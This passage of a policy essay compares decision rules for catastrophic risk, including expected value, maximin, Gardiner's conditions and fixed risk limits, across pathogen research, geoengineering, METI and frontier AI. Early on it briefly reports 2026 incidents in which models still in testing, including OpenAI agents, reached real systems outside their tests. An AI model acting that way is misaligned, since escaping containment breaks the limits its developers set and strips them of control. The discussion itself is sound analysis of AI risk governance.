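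Nolan reports that when Fortune asked Anthropic about its critics, a spokesperson repeated that the company wants to create a race to the top and remains true to its vision. Amodei defends the strategy more fully in his essay of 30 November. He writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, since the whole strategy depends on that claim.

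The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument from replacement requires only that Anthropic be safer than its rivals, whereas the statement's claim is that Anthropic does not meet an absolute standard of safety. Both could be right, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe. In that case it might be better for Anthropic to exist than not, and better still for nobody to be building this technology at the present speed.

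### How far AI research resembles pathogen research

The first versions of Anthropic's policy called their required safeguards "AI Safety Levels", after laboratory biosafety levels. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, doubts that the two fields are closely comparable. He listed differences between them before the events of 2026.

| Difference | Pathogens | AI, as Manheim described it |
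|---|---|---|
| What the hazard can attack | Bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists have studied intensively | Computers, infrastructure, the economy and political institutions, as well as bodies |
| Means of protection | Huge health budgets, decades of work on laboratory accidents and a treaty against biological weapons | At most a few thousand specialists, and methods that were almost entirely theoretical |
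| Standards | Mandatory reporting of diseases and established protocols for safe work | No required standards, and no body to receive reports of accidents |

Manheim concludes that biology offers limited lessons for AI, though he still finds the comparison useful. His list does not justify treating AI more laxly. If anything, AI calls for more caution, because it can attack more things and fewer people are working on protection. The last two rows also describe what people had done so far, which they can change. For example, if nobody receives reports of AI accidents, a government can create an office to collect them.

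In 2026, models still in testing at more than one company reached real systems outside the tests. These incidents strengthen the comparison with laboratories in one respect. They show that AI can cause trouble before anyone releases it, so containment matters during development, as it does for a virus that nobody intends to release.

The incidents also showed that developers can halt a model, examine records of what it did and change how they train the next one. Nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. A real AI accident can therefore be small, which makes a conditional stance more workable for AI than for pandemic viruses. If a thief copies a model's weights, however, the developer can no longer halt every copy, which is one reason to delay training until the weights are secure.

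It also helps only if the small accidents resemble the large ones. One of the incidents involved OpenAI's agents, and Amodei worries that more capable agents with equally poor alignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Downes quotes him as fearing that such agents could exist within 6 to 12 months. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck. A run of minor accidents should make a developer more careful, but it could also create false confidence that every accident will be minor.

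The situation described in the last row of Manheim's table has begun to change. According to GovAI, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all draw on the companies' safety frameworks. Amodei also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Still, the companies supply much of the information about their own models. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, in his company's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

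### Strong precaution or resilience

Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to do more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, without waiting for proof. Scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but the paper says it is generally agreed that the chance is not zero, and the harm would be total and irreversible. It argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

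A duty on every state has an advantage over a company's promise because it also applies to the company's competitors. If states fulfilled it, the first premise of the argument from replacement would fail. But the duty is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. They also set a very low standard of evidence. METI would fall under the same duty if its risk were merely above zero, so anyone who accepts the standard for AI has to accept it for METI or explain the difference. A duty to reduce a risk also leaves open whether a government should ban, license or inspect.

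Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think strong restrictions could do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform societies because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they benefit. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity figures for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

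They infer from this that people will have time to adapt, and say governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose most likely harms include inequality.

Much of the dispute is about where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor locate both benefits and risks mainly in deployment, so they consider the speed of research less important. The incidents of 2026 count against this, since nobody had deployed the models for that purpose. They could reply that resilience is still the remedy, because better-defended computers suffer less whether the attacker is a person or a model. That reply works for accidents that societies can survive, but not for the extinction that Druzin and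 colleagues fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. But they also write that they cannot be certain of their predictions and that they are describing what they see as the median outcome. Precautions are meant for much worse outcomes, which a median forecast does not rule out.

Independent testing, secure weights and incident reporting would be useful whether AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or far more dangerous. They would also reduce uncertainty, which both sides want. The main disagreement is about limits on development, which would waste a great deal if Narayanan and Kapoor are right but might be indispensable if they are wrong. Someone unsure which view is correct could support the first three measures now and make the limits conditional on the test results and incident reports.

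### Rules that would bind every developer

Amodei himself now wants legislation. His September essay proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. According to Ball, he still thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger; studying them had been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. It is coherent to make support for restraint depend on how capable the models are, but he described this particular condition only after it had been met.

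In November Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own, more powerful successors. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators, and he notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. He described his proposals as an early outline.

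Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. A speed limit could preserve a leader's advantage, which is a reason for legislators to design the limit themselves. This doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea, since it would also restrain the leader.

If a binding American law set a speed limit and the government enforced it, American companies could no longer say in their own defence that domestic rivals would ignore it. They could still point to China, which Amodei says is often less than a year behind. The limit could then last only as long as that lead, unless the two governments agreed on a shared one.

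## Whether one decision rule can cover all four

One decision rule for all four activities would be simpler than separate rules that each cover only one, such as a speed limit for AI. Anyone who followed the shared rule for one activity and ignored it for another would be plainly inconsistent. There are three serious candidates. The first is to maximise expected value. The second is to use maximin only under certain conditions, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The third is to forbid any activity whose chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit.

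### Maximising expected value

Expected value works best when people can measure gains and losses in the same unit. In pathogen research, they can compare the deaths an experiment might prevent with the deaths it might cause. The comparison is harder for AI because much of the hoped-for gain is wealth, while the feared loss is everybody's life.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If its goals turn out to conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies at once. Otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Let W₀ be the total of future welfare without such AI, and W₁ the total if the AI turns out well. Extinction counts as zero, so the planner accepts a chance p of extinction only if

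(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀, which means p < 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. The planner here also discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest chance of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
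| 2 | About 0.001% |

Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most estimates for individuals support, but they warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the survival of humanity. The economist Charles Jones found the same pattern in his models, where a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking at a coefficient of 1, but only much smaller risks are at 2 or more. Two planners who agree on every fact about AI and both maximise expected value could therefore disagree about whether to build it without either being inconsistent.

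### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

People can use maximin without probabilities, as long as they can rank the outcomes, but it is far too cautious to serve as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

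In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" precautionary principle that uses maximin only when four conditions hold. He adapted them from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
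4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, or the cautious option would not protect against an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people pay a small, certain cost to avoid a ruinous loss.

METI meets the first three conditions fairly well. Nobody can estimate the odds of a hostile response, we would lose little by staying silent, and the outcome could be unacceptable. The fourth condition is harder to apply. According to Hopster, scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a hostile civilisation is one. Mirror life fits this condition better, because biologists can describe how a mirror bacterium would escape immune defences.

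The rule does not fit solar geoengineering, because refusing it does not guarantee an acceptable minimum while the planet warms. Frontier AI fails the second condition for anyone who cares a great deal about new cures and faster growth. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads that condition differently, as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On his reading, extinction might satisfy the condition however large the benefits of AI. But a company that stopped building frontier AI would still not guarantee an acceptable minimum if other companies continued.

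Minimax regret, a rival to maximin that also works without probabilities, selects the option with the smallest possible regret. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that an iron compound might save. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the compound's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. Some scientists think the compound would save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die either way. The worst result of adding the compound is −17 and the worst result of leaving the lake alone is −12, so maximin favors leaving it alone. But the most that people could regret is 5 if they add the compound and it proves useless, and 7 if they leave the lake alone and the compound would have saved it, so minimax regret favors adding it. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the precautionary one.

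Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case so much weight. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear, while risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes as such. She thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. If she is right, Gardiner's first condition may be less important than it looks, because someone who avoids risk can give a bad outcome extra weight even when its probability is known. She also describes versions that give the worst case more weight without ignoring everything else.

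### Fixed limits on risk

Engineers and safety regulators often use limits instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. When a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

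A limit that regulators set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Applying the same limit to different dangers should also help regulators to be consistent, but in practice their limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British officials accept one in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss officials reject one in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. Differences in benefits or in the cost of safety might justify some of this gap, but Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits.

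The result also depends on what a limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. A limit for each laboratory can allow a much higher risk across the whole field. If 14 laboratories each run a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of starting a pandemic, each one stays below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but their combined risk is about seven times that limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting stricter limits when they cover fewer kinds of harm or a shorter time.

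AI companies mostly do not use such limits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that companies rely on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. A capability is only a rough guide to risk, because the danger also depends on who has the model and how well society can defend itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually state the risk they accept as probability multiplied by severity, but found none that had explicitly set such a tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 7% for this part of its policy, which only implied how much risk the company would tolerate. The problem persisted in September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described phrases such as "meaningful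 uplift" for someone making a biological weapon as too imprecise to enforce consistently.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use limits on risk to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They do not want a numerical risk limit to be decisive on its own, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

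### Three invented cases

The rules are easiest to compare when the numbers are known. Suppose there are three activities, and people receive the benefit only if no catastrophe follows:

- **A** has a benefit of 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000.
- **B** has a benefit of 1 and a 1 in a million chance of losing 10 million.
- **C** is the same as A, except that refraining carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000.

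Refraining from A or B is worth 0. The expected value of A is

(0.999 × 100) − (0.001 × 10,000) = 89.9,

and the expected value of B is

(0.999999 × 1) − (0.000001 × 10,000,000) ≈ −9.

In C, acting is again worth 89.9, while refraining is worth −(0.002 × 10,000) = −20. Suppose the fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
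| Maximin | Forbids | Forbids | Gives no answer |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids both acting and refraining |

Expected value and the fixed limit give different answers in all three cases. The limit leaves out the benefit and how bad the catastrophe would be, while maximin leaves out probability. Maximin gives no answer in C because the worst outcome is a loss of 10,000 either way.

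These verdicts come from plain maximin. If people know the odds, Gardiner's first condition fails and his principle does not apply to any of the three. If they distrust the odds, his principle fits B better than A, because B's benefit of 1 is easier to give up than A's benefit of 100. It would not apply to C, where refraining does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

Small changes to the rules would help with C. People who use maximin could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, 100 for acting and 0 for refraining, and would then act. A regulator could add that when every option exceeds the limit, people should choose the one least likely to end in catastrophe, which again means acting. But no such change would make the rules agree about A and B.

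Expected value gives a clear answer in all three cases only because the example supplies the numbers. The verdict on A would change if the true chance of catastrophe were ten times higher, and the verdict on B if it were a little less than a tenth as high. Scientists' estimates for laboratories working on bird flu have differed by much more than these margins.

C has the same form as the arguments that a careful AI company should build because others will anyway and that refusing geoengineering is riskier than using it. Both arguments depend heavily on the risk assigned to refraining. Lowering that risk in C from 2 in 1,000 to zero would turn C into A, where maximin and the fixed limit both forbid acting. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in measuring a model's risk against what competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected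 the others to.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

B also shows how a very small chance of a very large loss can dominate a decision. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every rule for such cases has some unwelcome result. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a 99.9% chance, then for one that gives 100 years with a 99.8% chance, and so on. Each exchange looks good because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only a thousandth of its current value. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person will almost certainly die that night, because the chance of any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

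Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- **Recklessness:** for any certain prize, there is some larger prize that would be better to gamble on, however small the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

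The proof starts from a rule that is not timid, meaning that a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a small reduction in its probability. Repeating this trade leads from a guaranteed prize to an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous one. If each trade is an improvement and the ranking is transitive, the rule ranks that tiny chance above the guaranteed prize, which is recklessness.

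The same argument works for losses, which matter more for precaution. A rule that is reckless about losses requires people to accept a heavy loss for certain to escape an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Expected value has this result unless there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety engineering, where a risk assessment usually combines probability and severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and multiplying it by a probability gives the same answer whether a new AI model has a one in a trillion chance of causing one or a one in two chance. The assessment therefore cannot distinguish a fairly safe model from a very dangerous one.

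A fixed limit avoids that problem but has a fault much like timidity. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator would forbid an activity with a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and allow one with a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The regulator could make the limit stricter for larger disasters, as many do. But if the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths would become 1 in 8 trillion for human extinction. Nobody could show that an activity met that limit, and tiny probabilities would again determine the regulator's decisions.

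Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both timidity and recklessness. If there is an upper limit to how valuable the world can be, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might count for almost nothing because distant galaxies were already flourishing. A reckless rule has trouble with a gamble that yields 2 with a chance of 1/2, 4 with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any possible prize, so winners would always prefer to give up their prize and play again. Beckstead and Thomas do not examine non-transitivity closely, but they accept that these problems are some reason to take it more seriously.

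So nobody can fairly demand a rule with no unwelcome results. A critic who finds a case where someone else's rule gives an absurd result has not shown that it is worse than the critic's own rule, which must also give absurd results in some cases. Someone might sensibly use expected value for ordinary risks and reject it for extreme ones, even if they cannot say exactly at what point they would switch.

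This excuse applies to few cases, however. A 0.01% yearly chance of starting a pandemic is small but far larger than 1 in 10²¹, and some researchers put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. Two laboratories running the same experiment should have the same rules, whether or not anyone has solved the paradox. Among the four activities, the paradox matters most for METI, where a person can imagine almost any harm and assign it almost any small probability.

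### The four activities side by side

People can compare the four activities using the checklist of relevant differences even without one rule that covers them all. The table lists each benefit only once to avoid double counting.

| Relevant difference | Gain-of-function research | Solar geoengineering | METI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of harm | A pandemic that could kill many millions | Changed rainfall, or a global disaster after a sudden stop | Unknown, possibly everyone | From cyberattacks to human extinction |
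| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a spreading virus | Particles fall out within years, but stopping suddenly is dangerous | Nobody can recall a signal | Developers can halt a model but not stolen copies |
| Probability and quality of evidence | Some accident records, with disputed estimates | Depends mostly on the chance of another catastrophe | No useful estimate | Expert guesses from 1% to 50%, and some minor accidents |
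| What waiting would teach | Little, unless people test precautions or safer methods | Much about particles, less about regional climate | Very little unless a search succeeds | A good deal if testing continues |
| Cost of restraint | Scientific knowledge and perhaps better vaccines | Little apart from the lost cooling | A project and some public education | Medical and economic benefits |
| Danger of doing nothing | Natural pandemics continue | Warming continues | None known | Less careful developers may take the lead |
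| Parties able to act alone | A small number of laboratories | Probably a few capable states | Anyone with access to a powerful radar | A few leading companies |
| Consent | Most people at risk have not given it | Most people at risk have not given it | Most people at risk have not given it | Most people at risk have not given it |

The table does not rank the four activities because none is the most worrying on every row. Baum assumes that catastrophe is much less likely from METI than from geoengineering or advanced AI, but calls this debatable. The last row, lack of consent, is the same for all four, so it cannot justify treating one more strictly than another. The other rows justify only some of the differences in treatment.

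**Gain-of-function research and frontier AI.** Governments have reason to prohibit some pathogen experiments while letting AI companies continue under supervision. Few laboratories do the experiments, society loses less by stopping them, and nobody can recall a released virus the way a developer can halt a model. These differences don't explain why American scientists need an independent board's recommendation to get federal money for borderline pathogen work, while AI companies still choose much of what outsiders learn about their models.

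A government can fund small outdoor trials of solar geoengineering but refuse to fund gain-of-function experiments that make flu more contagious without being inconsistent, because only the flu experiments could cause the feared disaster by themselves. That reason would not justify banning the trials while letting private laboratories make pandemic viruses.

**Gain-of-function research and METI.** Pathogens are known to escape through laboratory accidents, but there is no record of a message to extraterrestrials causing harm. This difference is a reason to ban the most dangerous experiments but ask only for consultation before a transmission. Using a different standard of evidence for each is harder to defend. American officials who assess pathogen research disregard results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Anyone who approves of this cannot consistently oppose METI merely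 because a hostile response is possible.

**Solar geoengineering and METI.** People have a reason to study geoengineering urgently because warming is already doing harm, whereas not sending messages to extraterrestrials does none. Yet the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have made a non-binding agreement that large-scale geoengineering should wait for adequate science, while the astronomers' declaration does not cover messages sent before a detection. The better evidence about geoengineering might justify a stricter rule for it, but it does not justify having no rule for METI, especially as a signal is harder to undo.

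**Solar geoengineering and frontier AI.** No government is about to cool the planet, so a temporary ban on deployment would sacrifice little. A pause in AI development would delay benefits and might let less careful rivals catch up. Someone could therefore consistently support the ban and oppose the pause. But some people oppose even small geoengineering trials because research creates pressure to deploy. If they accept research by AI companies, they need to explain why, since those companies face pressure to deploy from customers and investors.

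We would lose much less by delaying METI than by delaying frontier AI, and tests of AI models produce evidence that can change later decisions. These are reasons to postpone messages while AI development continues. However, the International Academy of Astronautics holds that a decision to reply to another civilisation belongs to all of humanity. If that is because everyone would bear the consequences, the same reasoning applies to frontier AI. The losses from delaying AI don't justify leaving the decision to a few companies, though they may be a reason to consult people quickly.

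### Consistent reasons without a single rule

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one rule. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols would replace "the" precautionary principle with separate principles for narrow kinds of threat. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that these practices can't be ranked by strength. A captain, for example, might slow down in fog, carry a second compass and keep well away from a charted reef. All three are precautions, but it would be odd to ask which is strictest or to look for a formula behind them.

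On this pluralist view, consistency requires that a reason against one activity also count against any other activity where it works in the same way, though other reasons may outweigh it there. The comparisons above rely on this idea, not on a single decision rule.

One objection to accepting several rules is that people can choose whichever gives the answer they want. An AI company might appeal to expected value because the benefits are large, and an opponent of METI might appeal to maximin because the worst case is frightening. Pluralists can answer by saying in advance when each rule applies. They might maximise expected value when plausible errors in the estimates would not change the result. They might use maximin when Gardiner's conditions hold, and fixed limits when a regulator supervises many similar activities and can add up their risks. When refraining is also dangerous, they would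 judge acting and refraining by the same standard of evidence.

This is partly just one long rule, as a critic could point out, but applying it still takes judgement about how good an estimate is or how much a benefit matters, and two parts of it can conflict. Suppose an experiment's expected benefits are larger than its expected harms, but it has a 5 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. It would pass an expected-value test but exceed a risk limit of 1 in 10,000. A regulator might apply the limit because the people at risk have not consented. To then allow an AI company to run a larger risk, the regulator would have to explain what outweighs the same lack of consent.

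## Whether past decisions set the standard

A regulator who allows one risk and forbids another can try to justify the difference by pointing to what society already tolerates. Supporters of a new technology often argue, "you accepted that risk, so accept this one." People who want more protection argue, "you paid that much for safety there, so pay it here." Both sides treat the earlier decision as evidence that its level of risk or expense was right. The European Commission assumes less when it wants new measures to be consistent with old ones.

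### Starr's benchmark

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to read acceptable risk from accident statistics. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had balanced the benefits of technology against its death toll by trial, error and later correction. He counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that figure to judge nuclear power. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

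1. People have long lived with conventional power at about four deaths per station per year.
2. They would have changed this if they had thought it a bad bargain.
3. Nuclear power offers the same benefit.
4. So a nuclear station that kills no more people than that is acceptable.

Starr also inferred that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. He thought acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

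The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged the second premise. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Someone living beside a coal plant may not know that the smoke shortens lives, or may not have the money to move. In 1978 Fischhoff's group asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought the existing risks were too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but its answers are a problem for Starr because these people were living with risks they did not approve of.

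The comparison also depends on nuclear stations replacing conventional ones. If a country builds both, its people face both risks, and someone who accepted four deaths a year has not necessarily agreed to eight. Gain-of-function research and frontier AI do not replace each other, so a person who tolerates one still has a reason to object to the other.

Governments did not settle at Starr's benchmark either. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but only 194 in the three decades after it. The OECD now thinks it legitimate to ask whether precaution still favours avoiding nuclear power, given the dangers of climate change. A critic could cite either the early expansion or the later slowdown as the precedent.

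### How uneven the record is

The cost of saving a year of life has differed widely between fields, which suggests that past decisions did not reflect one settled view of what safety is worth. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures from published economic analyses, adjusted them to make them more comparable, and divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

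At those medians, the money needed to save one life-year through toxin control would save about 147 through medicine. But a list drawn from economic studies does not show what anybody spent, so Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures more closely, adding estimates from experts. The NCPA, an American think tank, gives an example from that work: limiting radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per life-year. Moving money to the most cost-effective measures could have roughly doubled the life-years saved.

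*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) measured how strict governments were rather than how much they spent. Earlier comparisons had mostly used a few famous disputes. To avoid this selection bias, the team compiled a list of 2,878 risks from 252 sources and drew 100 at random. For each risk, they scored every year from 1970 to 2004 as +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 for a tie.

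| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

The average over all the risks and years was close to zero. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), summarising a later book on the same sample, likewise describe the two sides as very similar. The number of ties is somewhat inflated because the team scored the two sides as equal on 12 risks for which it found no regulations. The team also compared the rules as written rather than as enforced, and gave trivial and grave risks the same weight.

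A tie may mean that both governments were equally careless, so these scores cannot show directly whether either one treated its own risks consistently. They do count against the idea that one side was simply more cautious, because a more cautious government should have been stricter about nearly everything. The OECD concludes that governments have no "national styles" of precaution, and that a systematic pattern is hard to find even within one country.

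The political scientist David Vogel argues instead that American rules were stricter until about 1990 and European ones afterwards. Hammitt and colleagues found only weak support for this. Their preferred score, which gave less weight to uncertain judgements, shifted by 0.06 towards greater European strictness between the first five years and the last five. The shift would have been the same if three risks in every 100 had gone from being regulated more strictly in America to being regulated more strictly in Europe. Vogel may still be right about the risks that the public argued over.

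### What the pandemic implies about AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by using the response to COVID-19 as a standard for AI. During the pandemic, the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP to reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

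The precedent is weaker than it sounds, as Jones partly admits. He sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% to avoid the pandemic altogether. Nobody chose 4% as the amount to spend on safety, since much of it came from individuals deciding to stay at home.

Most of his case rests on the value of a life instead, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

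1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, more than the $85,000 or so that the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP, before allowing for how well the spending works.

To make that allowance, Jones built a model. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows the model's optimal spending for each year until the danger comes, with one assumption changed at a time.

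| Assumption | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

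These percentages look too high by his own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. If both calculations used ten years, even the first dollar spent in the baseline would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

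Spending could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with his other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. Counting one future generation would also make some spending worthwhile, even at a 1% risk. But the conclusion then depends on a disputed probability or on whether to count future people, and the pandemic doesn't resolve either question.

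The $10 million figure is itself a kind of precedent. Economists derive such figures largely from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs. Fischhoff's objection applies again, because some workers don't know the danger and others have no better offer. Other precedents would give very different prices, so advocates of high and low spending could each find one to support them. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens life by an average of 0.4 years. At the median costs per year of life saved in Tengs and colleagues' list, avoiding that risk would be worth $7,600 if AI safety were valued like medicine and $1.12 million if it were valued like toxin control, in the prices of the time.

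Valuing life highly can even favour taking the risk. Jones's spending model assumes that somebody will develop AI, but in a set of slides Jones (2025) asks whether anyone should. If AI halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, people with a coefficient of risk aversion as high as 3 would accept a 25% chance that it killed everyone. On this view, each of them cares only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

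### The reversal test

People may also defend an existing level of risk merely because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and under 6% wanted the other group's service. Some customers may have adapted to what they had, for example by buying a generator. Still, if people come to prefer whatever they already have, almost any level of risk will count as acceptable under Starr's method.

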